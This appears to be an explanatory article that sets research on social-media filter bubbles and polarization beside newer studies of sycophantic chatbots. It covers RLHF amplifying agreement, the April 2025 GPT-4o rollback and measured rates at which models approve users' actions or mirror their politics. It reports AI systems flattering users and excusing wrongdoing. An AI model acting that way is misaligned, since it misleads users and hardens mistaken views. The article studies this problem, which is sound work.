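# What research on filter bubbles and social media polarization predicts about sycophantic AI

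## Two forecasts about technology that agrees with its users

A filter bubble is a one-sided information diet that an algorithm produces when it personalizes what a user sees. In the 2010s, many people accepted the forecast that search engines and social media feeds would create these bubbles by showing people more of what they liked, and so drive citizens apart. Researchers now make a related forecast about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the worry is that a great many agreeable conversations will harden people's moral and political views. Researchers have tested the chatbot forecast much less than the one about feeds, which has had years of study, including large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 that barely changed polarization. How far that older evidence applies to chatbots depends on what each forecast claims.

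### The feed forecast

The earliest version began with readers' own choices. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, listed services that let customers assemble a private newscast or a personal newspaper. He called the end point the "Daily Me", a name he borrowed from the technologist Nicholas Negroponte. Sunstein granted that many people would use the new freedom to look further afield, but he expected many others to look for material that made them comfortable. Researchers call this tendency to choose agreeing sources selective exposure. It can lead to an echo chamber, a setting in which people meet mostly views they already hold, whether they or an algorithm did the choosing. In *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), Sunstein used the term "echo chamber" for the danger he saw.

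Narrow reading does not necessarily polarize people, but Sunstein expected it to because of a finding from social psychology. After people who share a leaning discuss an issue together, they tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. In 2001 he gave two explanations. A group that leans one way produces more arguments for its own side, so its members mostly hear new reasons for what they already believe. Members also care how the others see them, so they shift toward the dominant position. In a later talk, reproduced in Carnegie Council's *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), he added that people who are unsure of a view tend to stay near the middle, and that they become more confident, and therefore more extreme, when others agree with them.

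Sunstein's main illustration was an experiment in Colorado. He and his colleagues gathered liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs, turned away anyone whose opinion of Vice President Cheney did not match their group's politics, and had each side discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. In anonymous statements afterwards, the Boulder participants had moved left, the Colorado Springs participants had moved right, and opinions within each city's group had become more uniform. The experiment tested in-person discussion among people who agreed with each other, not feeds, so Sunstein's extension of the result to blogs and websites was an inference. He also did not think every such shift was bad, since the antislavery and civil rights movements had probably gained from the same process.

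Eli Pariser, an activist with the advocacy group MoveOn.org, focused on choices made by software rather than by the reader. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes the new filters as prediction engines that extrapolate what a person will want next from what that person has done and what similar people like. He thought this was different in kind from buying a partisan magazine. In his view, each user is alone in the bubble, while even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is also invisible, because Google does not tell people what it has inferred about them. And nobody decides to enter it, whereas a person who turns on Fox News knows roughly what to expect.

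Pariser thought the pressure to personalize was commercial, because more relevant pages sell more advertising. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview The Marginalian published the day his book came out, he said that a "Like" is a poor proxy for what people need to see. Few people click on news from Afghanistan, he said, even though there was a war on. His evidence there for the depth of personalization was slight. He and a friend had tried Google on his computer and got almost entirely different results.

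Sunstein thus attributed the filtering to people's choices and Pariser attributed it to algorithms, a difference that matters for testing their claims. If people build echo chambers by selective exposure, a more balanced feed may do little, because they will keep choosing what suits them. If an algorithm does the filtering, changing it should change what people see and perhaps, in time, what they think. In practice the two causes mix. Sunstein was already worried in 2007 about collaborative filtering, which recommends to customers whatever similar customers liked and so uses past choices to determine what people are offered next.

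### The chatbot forecast

A feed selects from what other people have written, while a chatbot writes a reply to the user's own opinion and can endorse it. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence or an impartial judge would support. The definition includes that limit because agreement is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a failure only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

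Much of the early research dealt with agreement about facts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, extended the idea to approval of a user's actions and self-image, which can't be checked against a correct answer. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong," the chatbot may tell him that he did what was right for him. This reply flatters him even though it contradicts his stated belief.

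Cheng and colleagues also set out the moral version of the forecast, in which agreement makes people more convinced that they are in the right. People trust the agreeable system more and are more willing to return to it, and their approval then feeds back into training. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, stated the political version explicitly and tied it to filter bubbles. It described research with 38 people in which chatbots that remembered their users mirrored those users' political beliefs. It also quoted the Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, who warn of a feedback loop that leaves people "increasingly confident in their misconceptions". The article acknowledged, however, that no study had directly tested how such personalization changes the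 way news is presented.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way companies train chatbots. After a language model has learned to predict text, the developer asks people to compare its answers, trains a second model (the reward model) to score answers as those people would, and adjusts the chatbot toward high-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the scores favor agreement, training amplifies that preference, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how. In the idealized case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* by exp(β·r(x, y)), where *r* is the score and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a model initially agrees with a false claim in 30 of 100 answers, and agreement always outscores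 correction by the same margin. If β times that margin equals 1, training raises the odds of agreement by a factor of about 2.7, and the model then agrees in 54 of 100 answers. If correction outscored agreement instead, the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

Much therefore depends on whether the scores favor agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies averaged a higher score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, a substantial minority.

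Bhattacharjee and colleagues found further evidence against the simple story. In three collections of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the preference was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. Results differed on invalid moral claims: voters in Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for a dataset that samples five countries slightly disfavored it. The researchers also identified other sources of pressure. Companies use AI models as graders in place of people, and in one small model, grading instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with instructions that suppressed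 those values. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to have this effect, so the result demonstrates a possible mechanism but not how often it operates. Placing a profile of the user just before the question also made models more sycophantic.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began a full withdrawal on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment,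 and since it had changed several things at once, the votes may not be the only cause. Before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it and the standard evaluations looked good, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### The steps both forecasts need

Neither forecast is a single claim. Each needs four things to hold, and any of them can fail on its own:

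1. Exposure: the system supplies more agreement than people would otherwise meet.
2. Influence: the agreement changes their position, or how certain they are of it.
3. Accumulation: the change lasts, or repeated agreement adds to it.
4. Demand: people keep choosing the agreeable source, and companies keep supplying it.

The sections that follow take the steps in this order and set the feed evidence beside the chatbot evidence at each.

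The first step compares the chatbot with whatever the user would have turned to instead, which is easy to overlook. A man who complains to a chatbot about his sister might otherwise have complained to a friend, who would also have taken his side. The relevant measure is the difference between the two replies, which cannot be inferred from a high rate of agreement by the chatbot.

Some harms depend more than others on effects that accumulate. A society does not become polarized when its members feel surer of themselves for a single afternoon. But if the man sends his sister a cruel message that afternoon, the message still does harm even if his certainty has faded by evening. Users' demand for agreement can also increase their later exposure to it, since their approval can become training data for the next model.

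### What researchers measure

"Polarization" covers several outcomes, and a technology may affect one without affecting the others. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Attitude extremity is how far a person's stated position is from the midpoint of the scale. Certainty is how sure the person is of that position.

Ruth is an invented voter whose town is about to vote on a rent cap. On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), she puts herself at 5, one point from the midpoint, and she is 60 percent sure that she is right. She rates her warmth toward her own party at 70 degrees out of 100 and toward the other party at 30. After she discusses the cap with a chatbot that agrees with everything she says, she is 85 percent sure. Her position and party ratings are the same, and she votes for the cap, as she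 would have done anyway. Her certainty has risen by 25 points, while her attitude extremity and affective polarization have not changed. On Sunstein's account of confidence, her position should later become more extreme, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Choice polarization is the gap between the final choices of people who first leaned in opposite directions, so it cannot be measured from Ruth alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) estimates the change in this gap by subtracting the effect of an AI chat on people who leaned toward a lower choice from its effect on people who leaned toward a higher one. For example, people might be deciding how much of $100 to give away. If the chat raises the gifts of those who leaned high by $3 and lowers the gifts of those who leaned low by $2, the gap grows by $5. If it raises everyone's gift by $3, the gap stays the same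 even though the chat has changed people's choices.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If ratings of a party have an SD of 20 degrees, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 degrees. If answers follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

Many of the findings on feeds are null results, estimates that researchers cannot distinguish from zero. A null result is more informative when its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is narrow. An estimate of 0.02 SD with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12 is compatible only with small effects. The same estimate with an interval from −0.5 to 0.54 is also compatible with moderate effects in either direction, yet a headline could report either result as "found no effect".

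*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2020 experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources, those that share the user's political leaning, by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitude measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity, and could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction. The experiment would therefore have detected a shift from the 50th percentile to the 55th, but might have missed a shift to the 52nd. The bound applies only to a cut of that size and length.

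## How one-sided feeds and news diets turned out to be

The fullest record of what people see on a social media platform comes from Facebook in 2020. In the paper that reports their experiment, Nyhan and colleagues also analyzed data on every US adult who logged on at least once in a 30-day period that summer. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. The researchers counted sources that scored 0.4 or below as liberal and those that scored 0.6 or above as conservative. They then measured how much of each person's feed came from each kind of source between late June and late September.

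The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting sources, which lean the opposite way. Most of the rest came from sources near the middle. Feeds leaned toward the user's own side, but few consisted almost entirely of like-minded sources. Such sources supplied more than three quarters of the content for 20.6 percent of users and less than a quarter for 23.1 percent. The pattern was almost the same among daily users, who might be expected to have the most one-sided feeds.

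Very little of this content was about politics. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7 percent. At that rate, someone who saw 200 posts in a day would see about 14 political ones, perhaps 8 of them from like-minded sources.

These figures classify posts by who shared them, regardless of what the posts said. For a conservative user, a conservative uncle's vacation photos count as like-minded content, and so does an article he shares attacking the Republican candidate. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included nonpolitical posts because content from people on one's own side may strengthen partisan identity whatever its subject. They also cautioned that a minority of Facebook users is still a large number of people. The platform had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so a fifth would be more than 45 million.

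### Political news and the effect of ranking

Political news alone was more divided. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) used aggregated data on 208 million US users from the 2020 election to compare the political news users could have seen, the news they saw after Facebook's algorithm ranked it, and the news they engaged with. They measured ideological segregation, the degree to which liberals and conservatives get their news from different places. The scale runs from 0, when both groups use the same outlets in the same proportions, to 1, when they share none.

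Segregation was high and rose from the first stage to the last. The researchers also found a substantial set of sources with an exclusively conservative audience, and no equivalent on the liberal side. Most of the stories that Facebook's outside fact-checkers identified as misinformation came from those sources.

This is compatible with the more moderate figures from Nyhan and colleagues, who counted everything in the feed. If a woman's feed is mostly family news, it can be fairly mixed overall even if nearly all the political stories in it come from one side.

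*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), an earlier study of 10.1 million US users, suggested that Facebook's algorithm contributed little to the segregation. Facebook (2015) published the main figures for users who called themselves liberal or conservative. Of the hard news that their friends shared, 29.5 percent was cross-cutting, compared with 28.9 percent of what the feed showed them and 24.9 percent of what they clicked. Ranking thus reduced the share by 0.6 percentage points, and the users' own clicks reduced it by another 4. Their friend networks had a larger filtering effect, since on average only 23 percent of a person's friends had the opposing ideology. However, Facebook also suggests friends, so those networks were not purely the users' doing.

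Solomon Messing, who had worked on the 2015 study while at Facebook and later moved to New York University, disputed the 2023 finding that ranking increased segregation. His letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), argued that the result depended on whether segregation was measured by website or by individual page. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives read the same newspaper site, but the liberals all read one columnist and the conservatives all read another, segregation is 0 when measured by site and 1 when measured by page. González-Bailón and colleagues had measured it both ways. Segregation by site rose after ranking. Segregation by page was higher to begin with, and Messing saw no meaningful change in it after ranking.

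González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same exchange that the overall average hid opposite effects. Even when they measured by page, ranking increased segregation in what friends and pages shared but sharply reduced it in what groups shared. Ranking also increased segregation among people strongly interested in politics. They separately measured how far audiences split into two distant camps, and ranking increased that split both by site and by page.

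Both sides accepted that political news on Facebook was highly segregated. They disagreed about how much ranking added to the segregation already produced by people's friends, pages and groups, and the page-level data suggest that it added little on average. Messing's objection also suggests that total segregation was greater than it appeared, because measuring by site hides some of it.

### Browsing and search

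A person with a one-sided Facebook feed may still watch the evening news. To study people's whole news diets, researchers recruit panels of people who let software log the websites they visit. Nyhan and colleagues write that this research suggests relatively few Americans have heavily skewed information diets.

*Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* compared four years of American television and web data. Online, adults 55 and over were five times as likely as adults under 25 to have a right-leaning, partisan-segregated news diet, even though older people are much less likely to get their news online. A theory that algorithms cause one-sided news diets would not predict this pattern. Segregation was also much more common among older people in the television audience, where personalization cannot be the explanation because a channel shows every viewer the same program.

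Web-tracking results may still be too reassuring. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing argued that studies that score whole websites, including those based on browsing data, probably understate segregation by a wide margin. Nonpolitical reading can also hide differences. If liberals and conservatives check the weather on the same news site, their news diets look more alike than their political reading is. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* therefore used machine learning to separate political articles from sports, weather and traffic in browsing records from Europe and the United States.

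Pariser's forecast covered search engines as well as feeds. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson et al., 2022) recorded both what Google showed people in 2018 and 2020 and what they went on to read. Partisans saw slightly different results, but the differences were inconsistent, and some arose because people had typed different queries or belonged to different age groups. Partisans differed more clearly in what they chose to read. In both years, strong Republicans engaged with more right-leaning news than independents did, and strong Democrats with more left-leaning news, although the gap between strong Democrats and independents shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 on the researchers' scale.

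Search may even make news sites' audiences more politically mixed. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) had participants place themselves on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. The average variance was 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search. These figures describe each site's audience, which can be mixed even if each visitor reads mostly one side elsewhere.

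### Extreme videos on YouTube

A more specific fear was that YouTube's recommendations would lead ordinary viewers, one video at a time, into extremism. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, looked for this in the behavior of 1,181 Americans. Participants installed a browser extension that, during the second half of 2020, recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized.

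Only 15 percent of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6 percent watched one from an extremist channel. Viewing time was far more concentrated, with 1.7 percent of participants accounting for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels and 0.6 percent accounting for 80 percent of the time on extremist ones. In a sample of this size, 0.6 percent is about seven people, which is enough to show that the heavy audience is small but too few to describe it in much detail.

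Most of these viewers had already shown an interest. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7 percent of views of extremist videos, and about half of the views came from links outside YouTube. Viewing time also rose steeply with participants' scores for hostility toward women in a survey they had taken two years earlier.

Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", which they defined strictly as cases where a viewer followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01 percent of video visits, and to 3 percent of participants at least once. The researchers treat these counts as a lower bound. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, and some of the committed viewers may have become so under the older system.

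Recording what people watch doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Many studies have instead used programmed accounts, which can't show what real people would choose. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, researchers scored videos from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and had accounts follow trails of recommendations. The average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 along the trail for the most left-wing accounts, and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing ones. The recommendations were strongly one-sided but became only slightly more extreme. A real viewer with the same history might have chosen milder or more extreme videos than the accounts did.

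*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. The researchers took real viewing histories from a large US panel and gave each history to four automated accounts, or bots. All four watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule: one took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random homepage video. If, for example, the bot that copies the person averages 0.15 on a partisanship scale and a bot that follows recommendations averages 0.05, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.10 to the person's preferences.

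On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied real people. The gap was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage for all 90 videos after the switch.

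The design isolates the effect of recommendations from a given moment onward, but it cannot remove their earlier influence, because the real users had already been using YouTube with its recommendations when the panel recorded their choices. The data also cover only desktop viewing after the 2019 changes. Within those limits, the recommender was pulling heavy partisans toward the center, the reverse of the popular account.

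### Why the studies disagree

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies of social media and classed 76 as supporting the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 as mixed and 26 as giving it little or no support. The studies' results depended heavily on their methods, so the count alone doesn't show how common echo chambers are.

Most of the studies (85) used platform data. A typical one maps who retweets or follows whom, uses software to find clusters, and checks whether the people in each cluster share a political leaning. They usually do, and the study reports an echo chamber. But people mostly retweet what they approve of, so a retweet network leaves out what they read but didn't share. One study in the review found that on Weibo, a Chinese platform, reposting was associated with polarization and commenting with consensus. The choice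 of which action to count can therefore determine the result. Platform data also overrepresent the most active and ideological users.

Surveys more often ask about everything a person reads and watches, and they tend to find few people in echo chambers. They probably undercount these people, since respondents forget what they saw and like to report that they listen to both sides. Both groups of studies could be right, because a Facebook group of vaccine opponents can share almost nothing but anti-vaccine material while the average Facebook user rarely sees any and the group's members also watch the local news.

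Findings also vary with where and when a study was done. Fifty-four of the studies in the review dealt with the United States, and American and British studies were more likely to find evidence of echo chambers than those from Germany, France or the Netherlands. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that divided networks may partly result from countries already being divided.

Researchers have also studied the platforms whose data they could get, chiefly Twitter and Facebook, far more than TikTok or WhatsApp. The 2020 figures describe a Facebook feed made up largely of posts from friends, pages and groups. González-Bailón and Lazer noted in their reply that the company has since added content chosen purely by algorithm. TikTok depends on this kind of selection, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used bots to find a Republican skew in its recommendations.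 That is a reason not to assume that newer feeds behave like Facebook's in 2020, although a lean toward one party differs from a filter bubble, which would tilt each feed toward its own user's views.

### Applying the same measurements to chatbots

The methods of these studies can be applied to chatbots, though the percentages can't. The most important method is to separate what the system adds from what the user asks for. If Ruth, the voter with a rent cap on her ballot, asks a chatbot for the best arguments in favor of the cap, she will get a one-sided answer because she requested one, which puts her in the position of a YouTube subscriber. If she says that she supports the cap and asks whether it is a good idea, a researcher can send the same question twice, once with her opinion and once without it. The difference between the answers shows how the chatbot responds to her opinion, and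 it corresponds to the gap between the YouTube bots. To learn whether the chatbot makes her whole information diet more one-sided, the researcher would also need to know what she reads and whom she talks to.

Researchers studying feeds could often label the source instead of reading the content. That doesn't work with a chatbot, because all users have the same source but receive different text, so someone has to score the replies.

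How often users receive agreement also depends on how often they state an opinion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 in 100 conversations contain a political opinion and that a chatbot endorses half of those opinions. A typical user would then get a political endorsement once in 100 conversations. The forecast about moral certainty depends instead on how many conversations involve people describing their quarrels and asking who was right, and these could be much more or much less common than political ones.

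Those conversations are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. If a small group consults a chatbot every day about the same grievance, they will barely affect an average over all users, and a random sample of a thousand may include only a handful of them. To address this problem, Chen and colleagues recruited extra participants who used YouTube constantly or had expressed strong resentment in earlier surveys. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled far-right viewing histories, which made up about 1 percent of those they had collected.

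## How often chatbots agree with their users, and on what

Researchers have separately measured whether chatbots approve of something the user did and whether they supply arguments for a view the user holds. They found that chatbots are much more one-sided when they judge people's conduct than when they discuss a decision.

### Approval of what people did

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured approval in 11 models. Their first test used 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an existing human answer. Most of these answers were top-voted replies on Reddit, and a few came from professional advice columnists.

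An AI model then sorted every answer, human or machine, into one of four groups: explicit approval of what the user had done or planned to do, explicit disapproval, implied approval, and neutral. Two trained annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other 49 percent of the time across all four groups, but 84 percent when they only had to distinguish explicit approval from explicit disapproval. The researchers therefore excluded the implied and neutral answers and calculated what share of the rest approved.

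Cheng and colleagues reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans. The figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. Humans approved in 39 percent of cases, so a relative increase of 49 percent would put the models at 58 percent. In the 2025 version of the paper, the models' rates run from 77 to 94 percent and average 87 percent, about 48 points above the human rate and 2.2 times as high. The technology news site The Decoder also read the chart in *Science* as showing gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points.

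These rates leave out most of the answers, because 57 to 86 percent of the chatbot replies, depending on the model, and 68 percent of the human ones took no explicit position. The table shows all the answers for people and five of the models, using counts from Cheng and colleagues.

| Who answered | Explicitly approved | Explicitly disapproved | Implied approval or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
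| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% |

Most of the 11 models approved more often than people did, but the more consistent difference was that they disapproved less. People explicitly disapproved in 19 percent of their answers, and no model did so in more than about 7 percent. These figures suggest that the main effect of asking a chatbot instead of a person is a lower chance of being told one is wrong. Mistral-7B, a small model, approved slightly less often than people, but it disapproved so rarely that approvals still made up 77 percent of its explicit answers.

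How much he loses depends on whom he would have asked instead. In one case, a person had grown close to a much younger colleague. A stranger's reply called the person selfish and deluded, while Claude praised the person's integrity for deciding to keep a distance. Few friends would have been that harsh, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend is probably smaller than 48 points, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure it.

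The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models' responses sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch because a park had no bins. Forum users answered that visitors should take their trash home, whereas GPT-4o's response described the intention to clean up as commendable.

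The 51 percent figure is hard to interpret. The human rate in this test is zero only because of how the researchers picked the posts, and a model that chose between the two verdicts at random would have sided with the poster half the time. To distinguish flattery from poor judgment, one would also need to know how often the models blamed posters whom the forum had cleared. The advice questions are better evidence that the models favor the user, because some of the human answers to them supported the user and others did not.

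The third test used 6,560 statements in which people mentioned a potentially harmful action, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a university document. On average, the models approved in 47 percent of the replies that took an explicit position. Approval rates ranged from 22 percent for a small Qwen model to 71 percent for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's rate was 57 percent, but it took an explicit position on only 8 percent of the statements. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates describe models from that period and earlier.

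### The balance of arguments

Whether a chatbot approves of a user's conduct is weak evidence of whether it gives a fair account of a question. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, examines the fairness of chatbots' accounts by counting the arguments they raise. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how many paid counting jobs to take on. Participants stated which way they were leaning and, in most rounds, discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. The researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the various choices. An AI model recorded which of them the chatbot raised in each of some 10,000 conversations, and human assistants who rated a random subset gave similar ratings.

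The baseline chatbot, which was instructed to be friendly and brief, favored the user's side. In an average conversation, 62 percent of its arguments supported the user's leaning and 38 percent opposed it. It gave significantly more supporting arguments in 23 of the 30 decisions and significantly more opposing arguments in one.

The economists also reported that the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favored the user's leaning. Their regression table implies a shift of about 14 points for any single argument, and the 29 points are the sum of two such shifts, one for each choice. The chatbot raised a typical argument for the higher choice in 41 percent of conversations with people who leaned high and 27 percent with people who leaned low. It raised a typical argument for the lower choice in 39 percent of conversations with people who leaned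 low and 25 percent with people who leaned high.

A chatbot that tilts this much toward the user's view can still present the other side. For example, when one participant was leaning toward taking on more counting jobs, the chatbot replied that this could raise the participant's earnings, but warned in the same message that repetitive work tends to feel longer than people expect.

Participants may have caused part of the tilt themselves by steering the conversation toward their own leaning. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote two standard opening messages for each decision, one for each leaning, and examined only the chatbot's first reply. The tilt was 23 points, compared with 29 for whole conversations on the same measure. Most of the tilt therefore came from the model's response to the stated leaning.

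The economists then sent the same 60 openings to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and 65 percent were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, so the baseline was fairly typical. Among models released since 2024, newer ones were slightly more sycophantic, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real and continues, models would take about ten years to match a version the economists had deliberately made sycophantic. That version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, and 77 percent of its arguments supported the user.

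This comparison is less informative about personal quarrels, because most of the 30 decisions concerned money, forecasts or public policy. A model could have become more willing to excuse its users' behavior without changing how it discusses a savings decision. The models had instructions to answer in about two sentences, and about a quarter of the replies contained no argument for either side. The economists scored those replies as evenly balanced, which moves every model's average toward the middle and makes the models look more alike.

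### Memory and long conversations

In both studies, the models had no information about the user beyond the question and a short exchange. Many chatbots now keep details from past conversations or store a profile of the user, which brings them closer to the personalized filters that Pariser described. Shomik Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested this kind of personalization, as Zewe reported in the MIT news article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. Theirs is the 38-person study that the CJR article cited as evidence of political mirroring.

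The participants used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then compared five models' answers with and without this history. They looked at how readily each model agreed with the user when giving personal advice, and how far its explanations of political topics mirrored the user's own views.

Agreement in personal advice rose in four of the five models. The largest increases came when the model had a condensed profile of the user, which fits what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found about profiles. But some models also became more agreeable after the researchers gave them text from invented conversations that contained nothing about the user. Part of the effect may therefore come from the length of a conversation rather than from what the model learns about the user.

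Political mirroring, by contrast, increased only when the model could infer the user's politics from the conversations. When the researchers asked models to guess each participant's views, participants said the guesses were right about half the time. Someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes and spreadsheets may never reveal enough about their politics for the model to mirror.

The design is good because it changes only what the model knows about the user. But it also made mirroring more likely, since each person's two weeks of queries stayed in one conversation. Someone who opens a new chat for every question, with memory turned off, gives the model much less information about themselves. The sample of 38 people is also too small to show how common such mirroring is among chatbot users in general.

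### How many people ask about politics or their own lives

These rates apply only when someone brings a chatbot an opinion or a personal problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. Among those who used chatbots, 32 percent said they had used one to find information about political issues, which corresponds to 13 percent of eligible voters. A voter can look for information without stating a view the chatbot could agree with, for example by asking when the polls close or what a party's housing policy is.

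Personal advice may be more common, at least among young people. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". They also cite a finding that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, but it comes from a survey of single people that the dating company Match helped produce, so it may not hold for everyone that age. Fewer American teenagers, 12 percent, turn to chatbots specifically for emotional support or guidance, according to a Pew Research Center finding cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

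These surveys count the people who have asked a chatbot about personal matters, but exposure depends on how often they ask. A woman who asked about a boyfriend once counts the same as a woman who asks every night, and neither answer shows what share of her chats were about him. The surveys therefore cannot show whether agreement about personal matters is a routine or rare part of chatbot use.

A small share could still involve many people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If one in 100 of them asked about a quarrel in a given week, that would be 9 million people. The share is invented, but it shows why a low average would not remove the worry about moral certainty.

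### The argument that chatbots moderate their users

John Burn-Murdoch argued in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a *Financial Times* column of March 2026, that chatbots move people away from the extremes. As quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he compared social media to the printing press, which amplified radical voices by letting more people publish. He thought chatbots were more like radio and television, which were expensive to enter and favored elites and experts.

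Burn-Murdoch's evidence was a simulation based on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. According to the critic James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play users and gave half of them opinions drawn from the survey. These simulated users discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent).

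Burn-Murdoch found that every chatbot moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, moved people toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them toward the center-left by similar amounts. He described the chatbots' positions as more moderate and closer to those of experts.

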